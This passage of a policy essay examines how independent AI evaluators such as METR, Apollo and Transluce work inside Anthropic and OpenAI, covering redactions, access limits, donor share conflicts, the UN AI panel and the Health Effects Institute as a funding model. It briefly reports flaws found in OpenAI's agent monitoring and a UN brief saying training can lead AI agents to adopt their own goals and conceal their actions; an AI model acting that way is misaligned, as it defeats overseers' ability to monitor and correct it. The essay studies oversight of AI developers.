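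The deeper investigation appeared on 5 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI was responsible for much of the change, though members of its team disagreed on some points.

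The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. It may have been less awkward for the company's investors, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and faster progress could make it look more valuable. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The May review is therefore a better test of METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic. However, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the estimate, writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own scaling policy.

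Anthropic made large redactions to the report. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR acknowledging that the redacted material included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. He adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop progress from speeding up further. Readers could see METR's answer on one of the most important points but little of the reasoning behind it.

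McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR was worried about.

The safety argument is serious, since a detailed account of what works could help Anthropic's competitors. But it would justify hiding almost any important fact about the speed of AI research, and Anthropic also has a commercial reason to hide those facts. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made a particular redaction for safety or commercial reasons. If a regulator or another trusted body received the full version, it could check without revealing the details to competitors.

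McCandlish also said that this work began well before Anthropic's programme for embedded evaluators and was separate from it. The heavy redactions therefore don't show how Anthropic will behave under the October terms, though they illustrate how much depends on the meaning of "narrowly defined".

### OpenAI's terms

METR's earlier work inside OpenAI came with much tighter limits on publication. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.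 OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI's November agreements let evaluators say more about the limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of Apollo's agreement. For instance, if OpenAI removes evidence from an Apollo report, Apollo can explain how the removal affects the report's conclusions.

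| Evaluator and developer | People and time | Limits on publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | No veto on findings about risks, incidents or practices; narrow redactions that METR can publicly question | Reuters |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication | Reuters |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | One researcher each, three weeks | Broad summary only; no independent disclosure of redactions | Reuters |
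| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff, four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Mowshowitz |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | Transluce |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models weakens Transluce's assessment a good deal. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and Apollo argued for embedding on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise before release. If Transluce finds a serious problem in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, the public won't learn about it from Transluce's report. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least ask questions. This is better than leaving the finding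 with the team that built the model, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule may prevent Apollo from publishing an employee's mistake as fact. It also makes a single whistleblower's account much less useful, especially when OpenAI holds the only documents that could prove it.

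METR has agreed to assess misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will see versions of the model from different points in training, records of the model's behaviour and the alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had asked for. METR proposed in October that independent evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement for another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

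These agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

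Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but thinks the company is retreating from what Altman pledged. Both judgments seem fair. Transluce and OpenAI plan to broaden access in early 2027, after their pilot, but have not settled the details. It will be easier to tell then whether the current limits are temporary.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can tell evaluators which questions to ask, but only if they feel safe doing so. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

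OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The two accounts may describe the same events, if the employees gave evaluators information that they thought was necessary but OpenAI thought they weren't allowed to share.

The effect on other staff could be bad either way. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Employees who don't know how much cooperation is permitted may decide to say nothing.

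OpenAI's November rules make the boundary clearer, mostly by narrowing it. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, which helps when they already know whom to ask for but offers little to an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing. The private interviews that METR requested in October would help such an employee more.

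### The evaluators' own standards

Evaluators have tried to avoid negotiating all of this separately with each company, mainly through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* dates the forum's AEF-1 standard to 4 December 2025 and its letter on embedding to 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. METR contributed to AEF-1. The evaluators who wrote these rules benefit from them, since every evaluator wants more time, access and freedom to publish. But the rules also bind evaluators, and the developers had produced no common standard of their own.

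AEF-1 combines a standard with a checklist of minimum operating conditions. Its guideline is at least 20 business days, which Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would meet but the six days on site for the Hugging Face investigation would not. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions it worked under, including which access requests OpenAI approved or refused. OpenAI can still refuse requests, but its refusals will be public.

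The letter, which now has more than 200 signatories, deals specifically with evaluators working inside companies. Its main conditions fit the autumn agreements unevenly:

- **Payment must not depend on the results.** METR and Transluce meet this easily because they take no payment. Anthropic's direct funding of Accenture could also meet it, if the fee stays the same whatever Accenture finds.
- **The evaluator must not have other significant business with the developer.** Accenture has trouble here because of its joint business group with Anthropic, part of a partnership announced in December 2025. Goodfire is a different sort of case. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. A possible sale isn't existing business, but it could give an evaluator's owners a reason to stay on good terms with the buyer.
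- **The evaluator must keep full editorial control.** METR comes close at Anthropic. SecureBio doesn't, because it needs approval to publish. Transluce controls its report but can't include results on internal-only models.
- **Developers should have limited time and limited grounds for redactions.** Transluce's agreement covers intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could include almost anything an embedded evaluator sees.
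- **Developers may withhold some sensitive data about customers and other third parties.** Anthropic's exclusion of customer data fits this exception. Its exclusion of model architecture needs a separate justification, because architecture is the company's own secret.

Nobody enforces the letter or AEF-1. An evaluator that insisted on every condition could lose the work to a less demanding evaluator, much as plants in Gujarat could look for a lenient auditor. The standards will have more force if METR, Apollo and Transluce all refuse the same terms. The November agreements suggest they don't yet do this, since OpenAI agreed to different access and publication rules with each assessor.

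OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who joins the pilot, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer has good reason to keep out someone who might leak its secrets, but it could also use a vague security concern to exclude a known critic. A body independent of both sides could do the screening instead, using published criteria.

### Is METR a meaningful check?

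Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that financial independence solves only part of the problem, because an auditor might still lose future business over an unfavourable report. METR could lose access in the same way. Other critics object that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what its assessors investigate.

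METR has long answered part of this criticism by making modest claims about its role. It has said that it did not audit GPT-4 or Claude, and that its early work on them consisted of informal pilots. It also wanted to correct the impression that it had official oversight of every developer and would warn the public of anything seriously wrong. By that standard, METR has done well. It has found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring and published both a clear criticism of Anthropic's reasoning and an estimate of Anthropic's progress that outsiders could not have made without internal data.

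This answer has become less satisfactory now that developers publicly present outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. Politicians and customers may take METR's involvement to mean that someone is checking the company, even if METR has examined only one training run and carefully describes the limits of that work.

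METR's staff have also argued that developers' willingness to share information limits outside scrutiny more than METR's own capacity does. If they are right, further donations won't solve the main problem. METR could keep testing released models without permission, as it did with DeepSeek's, but it could not repeat its November investigation unless Anthropic shared internal data again.

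## What if the donors own shares in the developers?

METR turns down money from AI companies' employees but accepts it from donors who have only invested in those companies. Several of the field's most important donors hold such investments, mostly in Anthropic. Their shares tie an evaluator's income to a developer's success, though this automatic effect is probably small. Donors are also free to stop giving, which is a larger threat to evaluators and would remain even if the donors sold their shares.

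### Donors who invested in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* still names him as an investor ahead of the company's stock market listing. He also pays for a good deal of outside scrutiny. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on how they manage risk, and he backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given away $150 million since 2019. The essay also describes him as a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. That would be a closer tie than the shares, but the claim comes from a critic and is less well established than his investment.

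Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic too. He gives mainly through his philanthropic organization, Good Ventures, which relies on recommendations from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the holding disclosed for Amodei in Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed to sell shares to the public, includes options and stock units belonging to her husband. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient's grants.

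The prospectus is less useful on Moskovitz and Tallinn. As Asianet Newsable explains, it doesn't name investors who own less than 5% and aren't selling in the offering. At a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, someone could own almost $70 billion of Anthropic without being named. So outsiders can tell that both men invested, but not how much of their wealth now depends on the company.

How much of the field these donors support is also unclear. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* credits Coefficient with 30–40% of tracked funding for AI safety research, based on about $336 million in grants since 2017. Elsewhere the essay gives the same $336 million as Coefficient's total for all causes since 2011. These descriptions can't both be right, so the percentage isn't reliable.

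The accounts of individual organisations are better evidence. Epoch AI's published donor list shows about $47.8 million from Coefficient since June 2022, around 96% of the total value of listed donations with a stated amount. More than half of the rest came from Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Epoch also earns money from contracts, so it depends on these donors less than the list suggests. But nearly all the large gifts it has received trace back to people who invested in Anthropic.

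Epoch itself invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio, and argues that any gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a research group but more awkward for an evaluator, because an AI portfolio would normally include Alphabet, and Epoch has evaluated models for Alphabet's subsidiary Google DeepMind. Anthropic's criterion that evaluators hold no equity in a company they examine will also become harder to apply if Anthropic goes public, since an ordinary index fund could then hold its shares.

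### Giving by Anthropic's founders and staff

The next wave of donations could be far larger. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimated in mid-2026 could come to $37.8 billion. Financial Express lists roughly 240 million shares per founder. At $74 a share, the price assumed in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, 80% of what they keep after the offering would be worth about $99 billion. If 1% of that went to outside scrutiny of AI developers, it would be nearly 14 times METR's $71 million in recent commitments.

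None of this money is certain, because Mint describes the pledges as non-binding and the founders have named no recipients. The founders can also keep control of Anthropic while they give. Together they own a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each founder can sell or donate up to 98% of their stock before losing a say in how that share is voted. An evaluator funded by the founders would therefore be accepting money from the people who run the company, even after they had given away most of their wealth.

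Anthropic also matches gifts of shares by its employees, and about half of them take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Some of this wealth reaches charities through donor-advised funds, which hold a gift until the donor recommends where it should go. The prospectus shows that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, can still vote 4.6 million shares held by such funds.

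### Charitable funds made of a developer's own shares

In October 2026 Anthropic announced its own charitable fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* reported that the fund would start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The prospectus puts the number at 846,840,960 shares, slightly under 5%, which would be worth about $63 billion at $74 each. If the fund gave away 5% of that a year, it would spend roughly $3.1 billion, about three times what Coefficient expected to grant in 2026 (about $1 billion).

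The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* describes the fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it is quite different from a foundation with its own trustees. Anthropic's board can add up to 2% more of the company's shares for every 50% rise in their price. A single 50% rise could therefore take the fund's stake from 5% to 7% and more than double the stake's value, because the fund would own more shares and each one would be worth more.

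Three days after the announcement, Anthropic still hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). For now, the best guide is the governance of the company that owns the fund. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the founders' votes decide who fills the other seats. The filing describes the trustees as financially disinterested, which offers some protection, but they don't choose the grants. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI* reports that Anthropic will also use an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors.

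Anthropic has said the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and gave the effects of AI on jobs as an example. It hasn't mentioned evaluators. It has barred the fund's shares from supporting political contributions or lobbying, which removes an obvious route to abuse. The bar would also stop the fund from supporting a watchdog's campaign for stricter laws, but not from financing technical evaluations. If the fund did support evaluators, Anthropic would have to explain how this fits its view that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on Anthropic.

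Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly". Paying for an investigation that delays one of Anthropic's products would be such a test.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI, raises a similar problem. A committee of its board will receive the full version of Transluce's assessment of OpenAI. If the foundation also funded evaluators, the same organisation would own shares in the company, oversee its safety and pay its evaluators. Epoch lists no gift from the foundation.

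Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard doubt that such structures can protect a company's mission. Fortune (2026) reports that only three companies have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. One failed, another has already been through a crisis, and the third is Anthropic. Fried argues that OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation in October 2025 did not solve the underlying problem. His argument is about control of the company, but it also implies that a foundation that cannot restrain its company when profits are at stake probably won't pay for scrutiny the company strongly opposes.

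### What a fall in the shares would cost an evaluator

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, with 60% of it in one developer's shares, and gives away 5% of its assets a year, or $500 million. If the shares fall by 20%, the foundation loses $1.2 billion and its annual grants drop by 12%, to $440 million.

An evaluator gets $12 million of its $30 million budget from this foundation. If the foundation cuts every grant by 12%, the evaluator loses $1.44 million and could probably cope by delaying a few hires. If the foundation doesn't renew the grant, the evaluator loses the full $12 million.

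| What happens | Evaluator's yearly loss | Share of its budget |
|---|---|---|
| The shares fall by 1% | $72,000 | 0.24% |
| The shares fall by 20% | $1.44 million | 4.8% |
| The shares become worthless | $7.2 million | 24% |
| The foundation doesn't renew | $12 million | 40% |

The evaluator would lose less money if the developer collapsed completely than if the donor decided not to renew the grant. Few reports are likely to move a developer's shares by 20%. If a critical report lowered the share price by 1%, the evaluator would automatically lose $72,000, which equals the expected loss from a 0.6% chance of losing the whole grant. If the evaluator thought its report raised the risk of non-renewal by one percentage point, it would expect to lose more from the donor's decision than from the fall in the share price.

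The same 1% fall would cost the foundation $60 million, five times what it gives the evaluator. The possible loss therefore gives the foundation a much stronger financial reason to discourage the report than it gives the evaluator to withhold it. The foundation could apply that pressure quietly when it decides whether to renew the evaluator's funding.

In practice, foundations often average their spending over several years, which would soften the automatic cut in the example. But a foundation short of money after a market fall might protect its older commitments and drop a newer grantee, such as the evaluator, altogether. The foundation would then be choosing whom to cut, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether its report had influenced that choice.

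### Renewal, selection and self-censorship

Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Redwood is one of the two groups that reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system, and Open Philanthropy had given it about $25 million over the years. The essay treats the drop as a sign of fragility but acknowledges that it may only reflect the end of a grant cycle. That seems quite likely, because Redwood spent only $2.9 million in 2024 and charities often record a multi-year grant in the year they receive it. Redwood was still working in 2026. Its accounts show that a research group can go a year with almost no new income, but not that a donor punished it.

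A donor can also shape the field without threatening anyone, by choosing grantees who already agree with it. In May 2026 Coefficient advertised for staff to help create new grantees by identifying gaps, recruiting founders and starting projects. One new employee would direct more than $30 million in the first year. This is a reasonable way to build a field with too few organisations, but it also gives the donor influence over which questions the field studies. An organisation that a donor helped to design will usually know what the donor thinks is important without being told.

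The founder of Coordinal Research, which built safety tools, said that spring that the field had "effectively one big funder", whom applicants had to convince. He had reason to be bitter, because Coefficient had declined his request for $1 million. There was also a good reason not to fund his tools, since AI companies had released similar features. Still, if there had been several comparable funders, he could have asked another one.

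Self-censorship is the hardest of these effects to study, because unwritten reports leave no trace. Even without a threat or disagreement, a researcher who knows that a major donor owns part of Anthropic, and that a donor's former colleague works there, may decide to investigate another company first. Karnofsky has said that many of his organisation's employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community". Such friendships could discourage criticism even if nobody owned shares. The best evidence would come from confidential interviews with researchers about projects they had dropped.

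### Too soft, or too alarmed?

Some critics think this money softens scrutiny of the developers, because donors don't want to damage a company they partly own. Others think it rewards alarm, because donors who fear a catastrophe fund people who share that fear and who need the danger to continue.

SaferAI is a useful test because its main funder, Tallinn, owns shares in Anthropic, one of the companies it rates. It scores twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from aviation and nuclear risk management, and it consistently ranks Anthropic first. It has also lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* counts three downgrades, although those figures show only two, and finds the ratings specific and apparently rigorous. The downgrades, which left Anthropic with a low score, count against the idea that Tallinn's money bought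 praise.

They don't rule out a subtler bias, however, because an investor may care more about Anthropic's rank than its score. If every company scores badly but Anthropic scores best, a cautious customer still has a reason to choose Anthropic. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board and gives input on the rating method. SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest.

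Anthropic may deserve first place. Its safety framework also compares well in the Future of Life Institute's index, but Tallinn co-founded that institute, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from an unconnected group. Because SaferAI publishes its method, someone with no ties to Tallinn could rescore the companies. It would be especially useful to check whether SaferAI deducts as many points from Anthropic as from OpenAI for the same missing safeguard.

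SaferAI's low scores fit the complaint about alarm somewhat better. The highest, Anthropic's, is only 1.7 out of 5, and a donor who worries about AI might welcome such low scores. But an honest examiner would also give low scores if the companies managed risk badly. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know whether SaferAI raises a company's score promptly when the company improves.

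Coefficient's support for Epoch is some evidence against the view that the money rewards alarm. Coefficient has spent $47.8 million on Epoch and provided nearly all its large gifts, yet Epoch describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good, says its staff are split on the question and admits that some of its research may speed up AI. Coefficient could still favour alarm in its other grants, and evidence of rapid progress is useful to people who want to warn about AI. Donors who hold AI shares also have a financial reason to avoid alarm, so if they do reward it, they probably act from conviction.

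Both complaints could be true of the same donor. Someone may sincerely believe that AI is extremely dangerous and that Anthropic is the company most likely to handle it well. Such a donor would tend to fund warnings about AI in general but little criticism of Anthropic. General warnings are therefore weak evidence of independence, especially since Anthropic issues them too. In the first risk factor in its prospectus, as quoted by Mint, the company warns that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Criticism of a specific decision by Anthropic, such as METR's May review of the company's risk report, is stronger evidence.

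### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

The argument about donors reached the United Nations in September 2026. In February, the General Assembly had appointed the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from a list recommended by the Secretary-General. The panel released a brief on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

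According to Byline Times, a British news outlet, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. That is a significant concession from a body whose value depends on its independence. But acknowledging conflicts is not the same as admitting that they changed what the panel wrote, and it would be very hard to assemble a panel of 40 AI experts with no ties to the industry or its donors. The UN can fairly point to its open selection process, which drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the website of the UN Scientific Panel on AI. However, the public can't tell from open recruitment how the UN handles a conflict once a member has joined.

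Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden had raised this problem two months earlier in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They noted that the panel's first report named its funders, the Omidyar Network Fund and the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, but gave no amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests. They added that this wasn't evidence of capture.

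The gap dates from the panel's creation. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the founding document did not even include a process for making rules of procedure. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have an assembly of member states that decides such rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest. This panel has no equivalent, so it is unclear what should happen when the UN acknowledges a conflict. The UN could require the member to sit out a particular brief, or only publish the connection.

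*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) doesn't read like a favour to OpenAI. The brief faults basic cybersecurity practices and warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI capabilities. This is less reassuring about donors who own shares in Anthropic, since they lose nothing when a panel criticises Anthropic's main competitor. However, the panel's most serious concern applies well beyond OpenAI, because it is about current training methods, which the panel says can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions.

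The complaint about alarm doesn't fit the panel very well either. Its brief does not predict a severe loss of human control, but it doesn't present the uncertainty as reassuring. On the day of its release, several members criticised apocalyptic talk about AI, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. One of them, Joelle Barral, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Barral is also an executive at Google DeepMind, whose parent company will own about 13.7% of Anthropic after the planned listing. Her job is a plainer conflict of interest than a grant from a donor who owns shares, and it is easy to find on the panel's website and in press coverage. Readers can't allow for ties they don't know about, so publishing every member's declaration would help more than arguing about a few members.

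### Four possible remedies

Many funders try to manage conflicts with a firewall, meaning rules that keep an interested person away from a decision. Open Philanthropy required the staff who investigate grants to list their relevant relationships and financial interests, and to update the list at least once a year. Its lawyers could then require disclosure, an independent reviewer or complete withdrawal from the decision. It also banned all staff from trading in companies on a restricted list. These are good rules for a grantmaker whose spouse works at Anthropic, but they apply only to the organisation's team. The policy does not address shares held by the donor whose money the team gives away, and everyone involved still knows where that money comes from.

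A stronger firewall would cover the renewal decision. The donor could commit money for several years and let someone else judge the evaluator's work against criteria set at the start. An intermediary fund could go further and hide the donor's role in individual grants, though it would need a trustworthy board of its own.

Selling the shares is the most direct way to address the financial conflict. In the hypothetical example, a foundation that sold its entire stake would spare the evaluator the $1.44 million loss but could still withdraw the $12 million grant. Divestment would help mainly by removing a financial reason to withdraw the grant. It would not change friendships or a donor's belief that Anthropic is safer than its rivals.

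Divestment also takes time. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and even after the listing Amazon will have to keep its Anthropic shares for six months to a year. A donor who has promised to divest still has a conflict of interest until the sale is complete, with a particular interest in a high share price. Donating the shares to a foundation stops the donor from profiting personally, but the foundation's budget still depends on the developer's value. Early divestment can also cost charities a lot of money. A foundation that sold its Anthropic stake in 2022 would have had far less to give away in 2026.

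Evaluators can also refuse the money. Refusing sends the clearest signal to the public, and METR's fundraising suggests that a well-known organisation can afford it. Smaller groups may find it harder, and refusing will mean giving up more money if Anthropic's founders and staff become some of the largest donors in the field. A rule also has to specify whose money it excludes, and METR's leaves room for money from former employees and early investors. A broader rule against money from anyone with a large stake in a developer would be more consistent, but the prospectus doesn't name most shareholders, so evaluators would have to ask donors and trust their answers.

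Finally, an evaluator can seek more donors, but this works only if their wealth comes from different sources. If the hypothetical evaluator raised its other $18 million from donors with the same 60% exposure to the same developer, a 20% fall in the shares would cost it $3.6 million in all. Epoch's list has this weakness, since Coefficient, Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are listed separately but all have links to Anthropic.

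Limiting any one donor's share of the budget would address the renewal problem more directly. If no donor could provide more than 20%, the evaluator would lose at most $6 million, instead of $12 million, when a single donor decided not to renew. Evaluators that can't find enough donors to meet such a limit could build a reserve instead. With $12 million saved, the evaluator in the example could publish a report its largest donor hated, lose the grant and still pay all its staff for a year while it looked for another donor.

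## How have funds between industry and its examiners worked elsewhere?

An intermediary fund collects money from several sources and passes it to examiners, so that no payer chooses its own examiner or pays it directly. The pool in the Gujarat experiment did this for two years with money raised for research. A permanent fund needs continuing support from sponsors, who may dislike what the examiners find. Four bodies have tried this or something close to it, with very different results. The Health Effects Institute did best. Its payers wanted different answers, and its scientists could see all the data.

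### How the Health Effects Institute keeps sponsors away from the science

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston, pays for research on how air pollution affects health. In 1977 US law began requiring vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other's studies. Dan Greenbaum, then HEI's president, called the result "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022). The EPA's head and the companies' chief executives decided they needed research both sides could trust, and HEI opened in 1980.

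The EPA and vehicle makers usually fund the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in equal shares. The industry half came from 24 manufacturers in 1986, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), and from 28 by 2000. Other organisations support particular projects. *HEI Sponsors* lists ExxonMobil and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) among them.

The EPA and the main industry sponsors must both agree to the members of HEI's board, so each side can block a candidate it considers biased. Nobody who currently works for a sponsor can join. The first chair, who served until 2001, was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. The board appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors.

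The sponsors help set the priorities in HEI's five-year plan. HEI invites proposals on those topics, and outside experts score the proposals. A Research Committee chooses and oversees the studies, and the board gives final approval after checking how the committee chose them. HEI expects to fund 20 to 40 studies this way between 2025 and 2030, according to the grant record on HigherGov.

When the researchers finish, a Review Committee that had no part in the study examines it and writes a commentary. Greenbaum (2012) told a congressional subcommittee in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* that at least two statisticians join each review, and that HEI's contracts entitle it to all the underlying data. HEI publishes every study with its commentary, whether or not the researchers found an effect.

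These rules deal with several of the biases found in sponsored drug trials, because a sponsor can't pick the researchers or suppress a result. They do less to prevent bias in the choice of questions. The EPA and the vehicle makers can each push for topics in the five-year plan, but a topic that both would rather avoid might never get into it.

HEI also refuses to take policy positions. Its board feared that if HEI supported a rule, people would read its later findings as a defence of that rule.

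### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's best-known project began with a dispute over data. In 1993, Harvard researchers who had followed 8,111 adults in six US cities reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study, using American Cancer Society data on about 552,000 adults, found a similar pattern. The EPA relied partly on both studies in 1997 when it set the first US limits on fine particles, and industry groups demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised participants confidentiality. *Prevailing winds* (Harvard School of Public Health, 2012) describes protesters from an industry-backed group on Capitol Hill, wearing white lab coats and carrying signs that read "Harvard, release the data!"

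The EPA, Congress and industry all asked HEI to reanalyse the studies, according to the EPA. Harvard and the American Cancer Society agreed to give HEI complete access to their data.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) explains that HEI excluded scientists who had worked on the two studies but considered those who had spoken publicly about the new limits. Its nine-member expert panel included Suresh Moolgavkar, who had argued that the studies might not have properly accounted for factors such as smoking, and Sverre Vedal, who had objected that they measured pollution for only a few years. An advisory board included people from the oil company Mobil, the United Auto Workers union and the EPA.

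Thirteen teams applied. The panel checked the best candidates for advocacy about the limits and close ties to the original researchers, then chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. In March 1998 everyone signed an agreement on data. The original researchers kept ownership of their records and could comment on the findings, but took no part in the analysis. Krewski's team used the records at a secure computing facility, and neither the team nor HEI could pass them on without the original researchers' written consent. HEI could show its own reviewers the new data from the reanalysis, under confidentiality agreements.

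HEI published the results in July 2000. An audit of the original records found a few errors, none of which changed the findings much. Krewski's team estimated the increase in deaths at 28% for the Six Cities study, compared with the original 26%, and at 18% for the larger study, compared with 17%. The team then analysed the data in many other ways. The link between fine particles and deaths remained, but it became weaker when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant.

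Both sides had good reasons to accept this process. Each had approved HEI's board and paid for its work. Critics of the studies helped supervise, and everyone agreed on the rules before anyone knew the results. The process protected Harvard's participants and gave industry a thorough check by people Harvard hadn't chosen.

It is much less clear that industry accepted the result. The reanalysis largely settled whether other scientists could reproduce Harvard's numbers, but some critics moved on to other complaints. The Fox News opinion piece *The EPA's Secret Science* attacked the way the American Cancer Society had collected its data and quoted HEI's caution that the reanalysis alone could not establish a cause. John Graham, a Harvard risk expert who had criticised the law behind the EPA's limits, approved of the handover to HEI, but fifteen years later he still wanted the data made public.

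The process was also slow. HEI had barely started its work when President Clinton approved the limits in 1997. HEI had timed the project to inform the EPA's next review of the limits, so the work wasn't wasted, but a fund that takes three years to produce its most important finding can't help with a decision due next month.

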